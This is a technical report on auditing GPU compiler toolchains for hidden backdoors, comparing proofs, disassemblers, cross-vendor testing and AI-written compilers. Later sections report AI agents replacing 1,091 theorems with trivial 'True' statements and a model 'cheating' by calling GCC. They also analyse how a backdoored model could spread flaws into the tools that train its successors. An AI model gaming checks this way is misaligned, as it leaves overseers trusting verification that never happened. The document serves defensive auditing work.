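Even a complete reading would leave room for doubt. ptxas calls nearly 40% of its functions only through tables of addresses, so it is hard to tell from the code when they run. Three very large functions each call more than 1,100 small routines that look for particular patterns of instructions and improve them. A backdoor that recognised one customer's kernel would look much like one of these routines. An attacker might not need to add code, since changing one latency in a table could produce occasional wrong results.

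A feature that NVIDIA apparently built for testing shows how uncertain this kind of reading can be. According to grigoryevko, ptxas looks for a file called `bugspec.txt` in the current directory. If it finds one, it damages the kernel by design, for example by replacing a register with the wrong one or shifting a memory address by 16 bytes. An attacker who placed that file on a build machine could then corrupt kernels with a genuine, unmodified ptxas, although ptxas would print a report of each change.

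But grigoryevko also writes that ptxas prints an error message whenever the file is missing. Users do not normally see that message, so some other condition probably has to hold before the feature runs. grigoryevko identified functions only by studying the ptxas binary, without watching it run. Anyone could settle this question by creating the missing file and compiling a kernel.

Reading the binary is therefore most useful for finding careless tampering and for learning what a replacement assembler must do. Finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a skilled attacker had not tampered with it.

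### Moving to AMD

A developer can avoid ptxas by training on AMD GPUs, where LLVM generates the final machine code. The test of Triton then covers the whole compilation path, because the auditor can compare finished machine code instead of PTX. The auditor can also build rocBLAS, AMD's open counterpart to cuBLAS, from source.

AMD users have a choice of open compilers for the last step. Mesa includes one called ACO that does not use LLVM to generate code. In *tinygrad + rusticl + aco*, airlied (2023) ran tinygrad on a Radeon 6700 XT with Mesa's LLVM backend and then, after some improvised changes, with ACO. Two years later, in the language-model tests on a Radeon 7900 XT, Mesa's Vulkan driver, which uses ACO, generated text faster than ROCm, AMD's own computing software, but processed the prompt more slowly. The prompt result is more relevant to training because prompt processing depends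 more heavily on matrix multiplication.

These alternatives are strongest on graphics cards. Booth and tinygrad list AMD's RDNA generations, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use a related design, CDNA. LLVM supports both, so it is the practical choice for a large training run, but an auditor would have fewer independent compilers to compare with it.

The firmware inside AMD's GPUs remains closed. It starts the chip and passes kernels to the units that run them, so malicious firmware could interfere with a correctly compiled program. Outsiders cannot inspect the circuits either. NVIDIA's GPUs have the same two problems, so switching to AMD removes the secret assembler without adding a new kind of risk.

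The main drawback of switching to AMD is that a developer with many NVIDIA GPUs would have to buy new hardware, adapt kernels tuned for the old chips, and test the results. AMD's software is also changing. In March 2026, AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 7.12.0 release notes* (2026) described a move to a new build system, TheRock, whose releases were still previews and separate from the production version. An auditor who made one version reproducible might soon have to repeat the work for the other.

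### Why two assemblers disagree

Developers who run the machine code that an open assembler produces do not need to compare it with ptxas's output. But many would prefer to keep the speed of ptxas and use the open assembler only as a check, which is a problem because the two assemblers' outputs differ.

Suppose a kernel has to load two numbers, *a* and *b*, multiply them and add the product to a running total. One assembler might write:

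1. Load *a* into register R4.
2. Load *b* into register R5.
3. Set R6 to R4 × R5 + R6.

Another might write:

1. Load *b* into register R2.
2. Load *a* into register R8.
3. Set R3 to R8 × R2 + R3.

Both are correct, but every instruction has different bytes. In a real kernel, the two assemblers would also differ in how far they unrolled loops, how long each instruction waited and which instructions they merged. NAK's output can also change between releases. Ekstrand reported that a new step for reordering instructions had cut the estimated number of cycles by 14%.

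Double-compiling cannot remove these differences, because NAK and ptxas come from different source code and follow different procedures. A malicious change by ptxas would be one difference among thousands of harmless ones, so the auditor would have to compare the behavior of the two kernels instead of their bytes.

For that, the auditor needs to know exactly what each SASS instruction does. PNF Software's *Reversing Nvidia GPU's SASS code* presents a disassembler for chips from Volta to Blackwell, which the company tested for agreement with NVIDIA's tools on about 620,000 kernels. An auditor can use it to read machine code without relying on NVIDIA. The company's decompiler, which is meant to show what the code does, is still experimental and doesn't translate some instructions, including ELECT and VOTE, which threads use to coordinate their work.

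## Can the compiled kernels be checked instead of the compiler?

Auditors can check compiled kernels directly, but so far only down to PTX, the last form of a kernel that NVIDIA fully documents. Several programs published since late 2025 can prove that a kernel computes the same function as a simple reference version, whichever compiler produced it, and most proofs take seconds or minutes. These proofs don't cover the next step, in which ptxas translates PTX into machine code. Auditors still rely mainly on testing for that step, and a test that allows for rounding can miss a small deliberate change.

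### Proving the compiler or proving its output

A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof that it translates every program correctly. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved it correct with Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof. One proof covers all programs compiled later. But de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira point out that the guarantee does not hold if somebody has tampered with the compiler's binary. CompCert's verified code becomes an OCaml program, so a backdoored OCaml compiler could produce a CompCert binary that does not match the proof. CompCert also relies on an ordinary assembler and linker.

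CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, closes most of this gap. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, so their theorem covers the resulting machine code. Users still have to trust the proof assistant, the mathematical description of the processor, and the computer itself. Neither compiler produces GPU code.

Translation validation proves one output at a time. If a compiler turns a kernel *p* into *q*, the validator tries to prove that

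*p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) for every allowed input *x*

The check works even if the compiler is closed-source, buggy or malicious, because the proof depends only on *p* and *q*. But the auditor has to repeat it for every kernel and every new compiler version, and a failed proof may only mean that the validator was not good enough. The auditor also has to trust the validator and its description of what each instruction does.

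Validators for ordinary processor code are not yet ready for GPU kernels. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the proof and the proof assistant Lean checks it, so nobody has to trust the language model. The system handles integer instructions, mostly in code without loops, whereas a matrix multiplication loops over floating-point numbers.

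De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira proposed a much simpler check in 2025, based on a numbering method that the logician Kurt Gödel used. Their compiler, Charon, comes with rules for computing one number from the source code and another from the compiled code. Each position in the program gets a prime number, and each kind of statement or symbol gets an exponent. If *a*, + and *b* have the codes 4, 3 and 7, then *a* + *b* becomes

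2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000

A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so adding, removing or reordering anything changes the result. If the two numbers match, the compiled code contains everything in the source and nothing else.

Charon covers a large subset of C, though not pointer arithmetic, and produces simple code modelled on RISC-V. To cover GPU kernels, it would need rules for pointers, threads, barriers, 16-bit floating-point numbers and tensor-core instructions. Optimisation is a bigger problem, because the certificate requires the compiled code to keep the order of the source, while much of the speed of the code ptxas produces comes from moving, merging and deleting instructions. A GPU version would have to give up those optimisations or include a way to certify each one.

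### Equivalence proofs for PTX

GPU researchers usually compare an optimised kernel with a slow, simple one that does the same job. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presented the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula, and then tries to prove that the formulas are equal.

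Softmax, a step in every language model that turns scores into proportions, shows what this involves. The simple kernel divides e^(*x*ᵢ) by the sum of all such terms. A fast kernel first subtracts the largest score, *M*, to keep the numbers small:

e^(*x*ᵢ − *M*) / Σⱼ e^(*x*ⱼ − *M*) = e^(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*x*ⱼ)

The two sides are equal because the factor e^(−*M*) cancels. A GPU also runs many threads in an unpredictable order, so the checker looks for data races, in which one thread changes a memory location that another uses and nothing fixes which happens first. Driscoll and colleagues proved that without races, every order gives the same formula, so the checker needs to try only one.

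The checker verified matrix multiplication, convolution and attention kernels optimised by people, language models and a compiler called TileLang. The algebra took less than three minutes in each case. The checker requires every array size, branch and memory address to be known in advance.

Vu and Tan (2026), in *Racer*, applied the idea to 2,408 kernels from 41 public code repositories, many of them written in Triton. They proved 1,698 equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in the other configurations. Their tool rejected 499 without running them, in some cases because a memory address depended on the data. They found 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown.

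One of these bugs resembles a backdoor with a secret trigger. A kernel in the attorch library should set small numbers to zero, up to and including a threshold of 0.5. It handles every input correctly except 0.5, which it leaves unchanged. Random tests would almost never try that value, but a proof has to cover it. If a compiler made a kernel misbehave on one secret input, the proof would fail in the same way.

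The newest kernels are harder to check because some groups of threads load data while others multiply. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) handles such kernels by first proving that the threads always wait for one another at the right points. The work led to fixes in several widely used libraries, including NVIDIA's CUTLASS and the model-serving program vLLM.

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) presents a mathematical model of PTX and uses it to prove kernels correct in Lean. The proofs hold for every array size that meets stated conditions, whereas the automatic tools check one size at a time. However, a Hopper matrix multiplication of 98 instructions needed 16,973 lines of proof.

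| Study | Kernels | Result | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driscoll and colleagues | matrix multiplication, convolution and attention | all proved equivalent | under 3 minutes of algebra each |
| Vu and Tan | 2,408 from public libraries | 70.5% proved, 20.7% refused, 82 bugs | 6 seconds on average in a sample of 40 proved kernels |
| Wu and colleagues | 189 configurations from 12 libraries and compilers | 105 verified, 64 flagged for possible errors | median of 14.9 seconds when successful |
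| Koska and colleagues | 9 handwritten, 454 instructions in total | all proved | 34,034 lines of proof |

These researchers were looking for mistakes, but an auditor who suspects sabotage has to take more care, because the reference kernel usually goes through a compiler too. If the same hostile compiler produces both kernels, it can make the same change to both, and the proof will still succeed. The auditor should compile the reference with an independent compiler or read its PTX. Reading it is realistic, since the simplest matrix multiplication that Driscoll and colleagues used has 185 lines of PTX, compared with 2,048 for their fastest attention kernel.

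All four studies also treat floating-point arithmetic as exact. This lets an untampered kernel pass even if it adds numbers in a different order, but a proof then cannot detect a compiler that orders the additions to trigger a backdoor hidden in rounding differences.

### How a model is divided among machines

Correct kernels can still give a wrong result if the compiler connects them wrongly. Large models are spread over many chips, each of which computes part of a sum. An operation called all-reduce then adds the parts together. If the compiler leaves out an all-reduce, the program keeps running with wrong numbers.

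*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that compares the graph of a model on one device with the graph of the same model divided among several. It applies rules such as "multiplying the parts separately and adding the results equals multiplying the whole". If the rules show that the two graphs have the same output, the division is correct. Scalify checked Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers, in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary machine. It detected 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software.

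Zulkifli and colleagues tested their method only on graphs for running models, though they expect it to work on training graphs too. An earlier tool, TrainVerify, is built for training. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) explains that TrainVerify checks the plan for dividing the work against a description of the undivided model. Zulkifli and colleagues say this takes days on the largest Llama model. That is slow for everyday debugging but acceptable before a training run that lasts months.

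Researchers have also verified some of the rules that XLA uses to rewrite graphs. Such a proof shows that a rule is sound, but not that a particular XLA binary follows it. An auditor who distrusts the binary has to compare its input and output graphs.

### From PTX to machine code

Koska and colleagues state that their results assume a correct ptxas. Removing that assumption would require a formal description of SASS, the machine code, to compare with the one for PTX.

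Valpey, Carleton and colleagues are writing descriptions of both PTX and SASS (*The ROCetta Project*, 2024). In February 2026 they released a test version of the PTX description that automatic provers can use. The SASS description covers the Pascal generation and parts of Maxwell and Volta. Pascal chips have no tensor cores, so the description is far from covering a modern training kernel.

Another approach is to translate SASS back into a form that existing tools understand. *CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu et al., 2026) translated 11,977 SASS kernels into LLVM IR, the form that Triton and XLA produce just before PTX. An auditor could in principle compare the recovered LLVM IR with the original to check everything ptxas did.

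Code recovered from compiled kernels is not yet reliable enough to check them for an attack. More than 90% of the recovered kernels that Zhao and colleagues could test gave correct results when run on an ordinary processor. The rest would raise false alarms, and a real attack could be among them. Machine code leaves out much of what a checker needs. For example, a register may hold a fraction in one instruction and a whole number in the next, and nothing marks the change. One Hopper tensor-core instruction names four operands but uses 164 registers.

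Koska and colleagues suggest proving kernels correct directly in SASS. By that stage ptxas has already made its changes, so the proof would not depend on it. Some of the reasoning would also be easier, because the chip issues SASS instructions in order, while a PTX compiler may reorder instructions in ways that NVIDIA has not fully specified. The obstacle is again the missing documentation.

### Who wrote the disassembler?

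An auditor can also disassemble the machine code and look for instructions that should not be there. The usual disassembler, nvdisasm, comes from NVIDIA, as ptxas does, so it could hide instructions that a tampered ptxas had added.

Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with 𝔽₂ Linear Algebra*, found that even an nvdisasm that has not been tampered with can show different machine instructions as the same text. In one file for the Rubin generation, for example, it omits part of an instruction that synchronises threads, although bit 18 of the machine code records that part.

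Gai's program turns the text back into machine code, so an auditor can catch such gaps by checking whether the rebuilt bytes match the original. After Gai corrected for the known omissions, the program rebuilt all 3.41 billion bytes of code in 3,225 files exactly. It inferred the encodings from pairs of nvdisasm text and original bytes, and it reports a contradiction if the same text stands for two different instructions. It would therefore probably catch a disassembler that disguised a malicious instruction as a common one, but not one that always gave an instruction the wrong name, because the program would infer the encoding under that wrong name.

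Disassemblers from other suppliers help only if their makers worked out the instructions' meanings independently. *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (2026) describes 975 instruction forms for one Blackwell chip and checks them against nvdisasm.

The best independent evidence comes from running instructions on the chip. Baddouh, Payer and Rogers, in *EoSS*, also take their instruction list from NVIDIA's software, but then generate instructions and run them on real GPUs. If an instruction labelled as an addition does something else, a test can show it. The auditor then relies on the hardware instead of the disassembler, but only for the cases tested.

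### Comparing two toolchains within a tolerance

Testing can cover the whole compilation path, including ptxas. An auditor compiles the same kernel with two toolchains, or runs it on two makes of GPU, and compares the outputs. Triton kernels suit this well because they are compiled through ptxas for NVIDIA chips but through LLVM alone for AMD chips, so a backdoor in ptxas would affect only the NVIDIA results.

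Checking is difficult because results from uncompromised toolchains differ too. Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no" by computing a score for each, on machines that keep four significant digits. The score for "yes" is 10.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004. Toolchain A adds the small numbers first, gets 0.012, and rounds the total to 10.01. Toolchain B adds from left to right, loses each small number to rounding, and gets 10.00. The score for "no" is 9.99 with both.

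The auditor sees a benign difference of 0.01 and sets a tolerance of 0.02 to allow for larger differences on other inputs. A hostile version of toolchain B then lowers the score for "yes" by 0.01 and raises the score for "no" by 0.01.

| Toolchain | "Yes" | "No" | Largest difference from A | Within 0.02? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.01 | 9.99 | – | – | yes |
| B, honest | 10.00 | 9.99 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
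| B, hostile | 9.99 | 10.00 | 0.02 | yes | no |

The hostile version passes the test and changes the decision. In general, a tolerance of *t* lets an attacker reverse any choice between two scores less than 2*t* apart, because each score can move by *t*. A smaller tolerance lets an attacker reverse fewer choices but rejects more untampered kernels.

Wrong formulas get through tests in practice. Six of the bugs that Vu and Tan found produced errors smaller than the tests allowed. In one, a kernel should have subtracted a small constant when recovering a variance from a stored value, but it added the constant instead. Vu and Tan estimate that even testing every possible input with the usual tolerances would find only 47 of the 82 bugs.

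Auditors can learn more from a comparison by looking at the pattern of differences as well as their size. If an untampered kernel's errors scatter randomly on both sides of zero by about 0.01, their average over 10,000 independent outputs should be around 0.01 / √10,000 = 0.0001, so a kernel that always lowers a score by 0.01 would stand out clearly. This test would not expose a kernel that lowers the score only for a secret trigger, which is why proofs and tests work better together than either does alone.

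### Making honest results identical

Kernels that use integer arithmetic can be compared without a tolerance, because integers give the same sum in any order and uncompromised toolchains must therefore agree on every bit. The product of two 8-bit integers has a magnitude of at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold more than 131,000 such products without overflowing. If two toolchains' kernels give different results, one toolchain has a bug or has tampered with its kernel.

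How much integer arithmetic slows a model down depends on the precision it needs. NVIDIA rates the A100's tensor cores at 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, twice the rate for 16-bit floating-point numbers. Models that work with 8-bit integers could therefore run at least as fast as they do in 16-bit floating point. Training usually needs more precision. A developer can split each 16-bit integer into two 8-bit halves, but each multiplication then becomes four, so even at twice the rate the work takes about twice as long as in floating point. Integers also cover a narrower range than floating-point numbers, so the program has to keep rescaling them, which takes more time and can reduce accuracy.

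Floating-point results can also match if both toolchains add the numbers in the same order and round at the same points. On two GPUs of the same model, this mainly means fixing the tile size and how threads share each sum. Developers lose the benefit of autotuning for each machine, and threads sometimes must wait their turn to add a result. The slowdown varies by kernel.

Getting matching results from two makes of GPU is much slower. Ordinary additions and multiplications follow a common standard, but tensor cores add several products internally and round them in their own way. Avoiding tensor cores would cut an A100 from 312 trillion operations a second to 19.5 trillion, a sixteenth of the speed, which is too slow for a whole training run.

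A software model of the chip may be a better independent check. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes the arithmetic of three generations of tensor cores in a form that automatic provers can use. *SFU-Sim* (2026) models the instructions that approximate functions such as square roots, and is meant to reproduce NVIDIA's results bit for bit. An auditor could use such models to compute, on an ordinary processor, exactly what the GPU should have produced for a sample of a training run's inputs. This would be slow, but the auditor would need neither ptxas nor a second GPU.

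### How many kernels would an auditor have to check?

Vu and Tan write that a few dozen operators, such as matrix multiplication and attention, account for nearly all of a language model's computation. Each needs several kernels, because training runs forwards and backwards through the model and uses arrays of different sizes. As a rough guess, 40 operators, two directions and five sizes would make 400 kernels. Checking them all would take 40 minutes at Vu and Tan's average of 6 seconds each, or 20 hours at three minutes each. Even if the guess is ten times too low, a small cluster could finish in a day or so.

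Kernels that the tools cannot handle would take up most of the effort. If the tools could not handle a fifth of the kernels, as in Vu and Tan's sample, about 80 of the 400 would remain, and an attacker would have good reason to hide a change in one of them. Developers could rewrite those kernels more simply, which would probably make them slower, or prove them correct by hand. Koska and colleagues needed about 75 lines of proof per instruction, so a kernel with 2,000 instructions would need about 150,000 lines. They used AI models to help write their proofs and Lean to check them.

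## Can AI write the independent second compiler?

AI can now write a C compiler good enough to try as the trusted compiler in diverse double-compiling (DDC), for a fraction of the cost of a human team. But the best-known AI-written compilers handle only C, and testing LLVM requires a compiler that handles C++. It is also hard to show that an AI-written compiler is independent of the one under test, because developers may have used the same model on both.

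### Claude's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote a C compiler in early 2026. They worked for two weeks without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler built a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V. It also compiled SQLite, Postgres, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

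Claude's compiler fell short in several ways. On x86 machines, Linux starts in a 16-bit mode, and the startup code has to fit in 32 KB. The compiler's output for this code was more than 60 KB, so it calls GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs it compiled were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end of development, new features and bug fixes often broke existing features.

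Random testing exposed more serious faults. Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, cites an early test in which the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one random program generator and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repair each fault he found. After 11 repairs, tests with about 200,000 new programs from each generator found no further mistranslations. The generators cover only part of the C language, so other faults probably remain.

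### Which of DDC's requirements are easy?

Many of these weaknesses do not matter for DDC, because the only program the trusted compiler has to translate correctly is the source code of the suspect compiler's parent.

| Property | Does DDC need it? | Claude's C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Produces fast programs | no | slower than unoptimised GCC |
| Rejects faulty source code | no | does this very poorly, according to Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler* |
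| Handles the language of the parent's source | yes | C only |
| Translates that source correctly | yes | good on random tests after repairs |
| Has its own assembler and linker | yes, unless the auditor trusts others | buggy |
| Comes from clean build tools | yes | needs a Rust compiler |

Correct translation is the hardest of these to achieve, but an accidental fault would almost always show up as a mismatch. The auditor would then lose time looking for the cause but would not wrongly clear the suspect compiler.

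The language is a bigger obstacle, because Claude's compiler only compiles C, and Clang and current versions of GCC are written in C++. An auditor could use it to build GCC 4.7, the last version that needs only a C compiler, and then build newer versions until one can compile Clang. Carlini's list of compiled programs does not include GCC, so somebody would have to try this. If it worked, the auditor would have a second route to a modern GCC, besides Guix's, which starts from a 357-byte seed, and could check whether both routes produce the same binary.

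Writing the second compiler in Rust also weakens a test of LLVM, because the standard Rust compiler uses LLVM to generate machine code. A backdoor in LLVM could reach the compiler meant to expose it. An auditor could avoid this by having the agents write in plain C and compiling the result with the small tools in the Guix chain.

The agents must also never see the binary under test. If they were told to keep correcting the compiler until the DDC result matched, they could succeed by copying the backdoor or by running the suspect compiler. Carlini says Claude "simply cheats" when it calls GCC for the 16-bit code. He also used GCC as a reference for finding faults, compiling most of the Linux kernel with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. An auditor testing GCC should use a different reference.

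### Compilers with machine-checked proofs

A proof that the compiler translates correctly would be better evidence than random tests, and AI has made such proofs much faster to produce. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Claude prove one step of a compiler correct in about 96 hours. Experts had needed several months for a closely related step. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler that Claude wrote entirely, including the language definition and the proofs.

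The largest of these projects covers most of a C compiler. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to move the verified core of CompCert from the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) to Lean. One expert directed the agents for about six weeks, and only three of the 1,071 messages to them contained technical direction. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs. The resulting compiler passed its tests on real programs, including the 232,586 lines of SQLite.

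An early review of the project found that the agents had replaced 1,091 of the theorems with "True", which is trivial to prove. The code still built without errors. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody has to check that the theorem is the intended one.

Like the original CompCert, CompCert4Lean leaves some of the work to unverified programs. Its users have to trust the Lean compiler, an ordinary C compiler that processes its output, the parser, the assembler and the linker.

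### CASS and other AI translators for GPUs

Researchers have also trained models to translate GPU code directly rather than write a compiler to do it. For *CASS*, Heakl, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) collected CUDA programs from public repositories and generated more with a language model. They converted the programs to HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and compiled both versions. With some additional programs, this gave them about 70,000 matching pairs of NVIDIA and AMD code for training. Their first model correctly translated NVIDIA assembly (SASS) into AMD assembly in 37.5% of the benchmark tasks. The 2026 version of *CASS* (Heakl, Stahl and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 69.1% and reached 88.2% for translating CUDA source code to HIP.

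That is useful for research, because a developer moving an old program to AMD can test each translation and repair or discard the bad ones. A trusted tool has to be right without such testing and repair. If each kernel has a 69.1% chance of being translated correctly and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten of ten kernels right is 0.691¹⁰, or about 2.5%. An auditor who used CASS to check the output of ptxas would get a false alarm for about three in ten honest kernels. A model might also produce typical code and leave out the kind of odd instruction the auditor is looking for.

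*AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster and more accurate system that translates Triton kernels into PTX. GPT-6 Astra wrote the PTX, tested it and improved it over many rounds. On 22 kernels, the resulting code ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's own output. The researchers counted a kernel as correct if its results fell within a numerical tolerance, and they also formally verified some kernels. When they limited the model to instructions that the existing verifier supported, the speed advantage disappeared.

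An auditor could use this approach for the equivalence proofs in the previous section, which need a simple reference kernel from an independent source. The model could write the kernel in PTX without Triton or LLVM, and it would not need to be fast.

For most purposes, a model that writes a compiler is easier to trust than a model that acts as one. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, points out that people can inspect, verify and reuse a tool that a model has written, in contrast to direct translation by the model. The written tool also takes less computation to run. Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, notes that a language model performs billions of operations for each token, while an ordinary algorithm can plan a kernel's memory in milliseconds.

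An AI-written PTX-to-SASS assembler would help an auditor most. Agents could build on the open assemblers NAK and GASS, though they would face the same gaps in NVIDIA's documentation. Comparing such an assembler with ptxas would also reveal ordinary bugs. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* reports that AI-run random testing quickly found many mistranslations in ptxas, and found them at roughly the same rate in AMD's open backend.

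### Do AI-written programs fail independently?

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, which Wheeler discussed, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment, including its million random inputs, with agents that ran models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

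Many of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different suppliers made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

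Using several programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, evaluated such voting across 224 problems and twelve models. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the benefit that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when one model wrote all five.

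It is unclear whether better models will be more independent. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, whereas *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. The second result comes mainly from models answering questions, so the first is probably a better guide to compilers. Shared errors also appear in forecasting and law. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

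### What shared errors mean for DDC

Wheeler's reply to Knight and Leveson also applies to AI-written compilers. Two such compilers could easily misread the same rule of C, but they would not contain the same backdoor by accident.

However, an attacker may be able to choose part of the source code that DDC compiles. Suppose the suspect compiler's ancestors and the AI-written compiler both mistranslate the same unusual expression. An attacker who knew this could contribute a harmless-looking line that becomes a backdoor only when mistranslated. Both builds would contain the backdoor, and the binaries would match. Shared errors therefore matter most when someone can search for them and get code accepted into the project under test.

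Common ancestry is a weaker objection. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) says that LLVM and GCC were clearly in Claude's training data and that Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. Lattner created LLVM, so he is well placed to recognise its design. But a trusting-trust backdoor does not appear in the public source code, so a model cannot learn it from that code. The model could still learn ordinary bugs, or a backdoor that somebody had left in the source.

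A flaw planted in the model itself is more worrying. AI makes Wheeler's idea of a secret, purpose-written compiler practical, but an attacker could corrupt the model that will write it. For DDC to miss a backdoor, the model would have to add code to the new compiler that made DDC reproduce the suspect binary's backdoor byte for byte. This is difficult unless the same attacker controls both the model and the suspect binary.

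An auditor can make the attack harder still by having models from several suppliers each write a compiler. At Carlini's price, five would cost about $100,000. The auditor should investigate any mismatch rather than take a majority vote, because one clean compiler is enough to expose a backdoor that the other four share.

### When models write the tools that train their successors

A backdoor might also spread through the models. A tampered toolchain trains a model, the model writes the next toolchain, and that toolchain trains the next model. For the backdoor to survive, all of this would have to happen:

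- The tampered compiler changes the model's weights so that the model puts a particular flaw into compiler code and otherwise behaves normally.
- The behaviour survives the rest of the model's training.
- Developers have the model write or modify a build tool, and the flaw gets past their reviews and tests.
- Developers use that tool to train the next model, and the flaw changes the new model in the same way.

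If each of these had a 90% chance of success, the backdoor would survive one generation about 66% of the time and five generations about 12% of the time. The real chances are unknown and probably much lower. Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor exactly, whereas a model would have to write a complete attack on training from memory and make it fit source code that had since changed. The attack would also appear in that source code, where a reader could find it.

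An attacker could tamper with the model's output instead of its training. A language model runs on compiled kernels whenever it writes code, so a hostile compiler could make those kernels change a few tokens, such as replacing "<=" with "<" in a safety check, without altering the weights. The flaw would still appear in source code that people can read, and it would have to lead to a new compiler that could repeat the attack.

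The earlier experiments bear on separate parts of this path. Loose and colleagues trained a model to write more exploitable code on one platform, which shows that weights can hold this kind of behaviour, but they did not use a hostile compiler. Further training destroyed most of the backdoors that relied on rounding, which suggests that a compiler would have to change the weights in a way that better survives training.

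CASS offers a way to test a version of the loop that involves no source code. Its training pairs match SASS from NVIDIA's closed compiler with AMD code. If a tampered ptxas had added the same extra instructions to many of the SASS kernels, the AMD versions would not have them, and a model trained to translate SASS to AMD code might learn to leave them out. An auditor who used that model to examine SASS would then miss the tampering. A model trained to translate AMD code to SASS might learn to add the instructions. A backdoor aimed at one rare kernel would probably appear too rarely in the training data for a model to learn it. Researchers could measure these effects safely by adding a harmless marker to some of the SASS before training.

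When a model writes source code, developers can break the loop by having someone read it, but they may be tempted to skip that review. The developer of the Axon compiler relied on its proofs and did not examine the code they covered. Regehr, who has spent years finding faults in compilers, did not try to understand the repairs that Codex made to Claude's compiler.

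## What would a state have to do, and what would it still be trusting?

About a dozen specialists could probably check the open part of a state's GPU toolchain in two years. To check the closed part as well, they would mainly need the state to get the chip maker's source code. Even then, the state would be trusting the chips and their built-in firmware.

### A state that hosts the chip maker

The United States is in the best position, because NVIDIA, AMD and Google all have their headquarters there. It could require access to the ptxas source code by law or as a condition of government contracts. Its evaluators could then double-compile ptxas, NVIDIA's other closed compilers and the driver on their own computers. They would have to read a great deal of source code, but they would need no new technique. A host state could therefore check the whole path from Python to machine code, perhaps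 within three years.

Other countries would have little reason to accept the result. A government that can demand NVIDIA's source code may also be able to demand a backdoor, so foreign customers would want their own evaluators at the build. The US also depends on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of NVIDIA's advanced GPUs.

### A state that buys its chips

A buyer can check Triton, XLA and LLVM as thoroughly as the US can, because their source code is public. To check the compilation steps after PTX, the buyer needs NVIDIA's cooperation, and a dispute in 2025 suggests that even a very large customer may get only a statement from the company.

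On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that officials told the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over relevant materials. According to TRT World, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that US experts had revealed that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty.

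That same evening, NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. It later published a blog post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In that post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber compared a hidden off switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He wrote that product security needs internal testing and independent validation, but he offered no source code, build records or outside evaluation for the H20.

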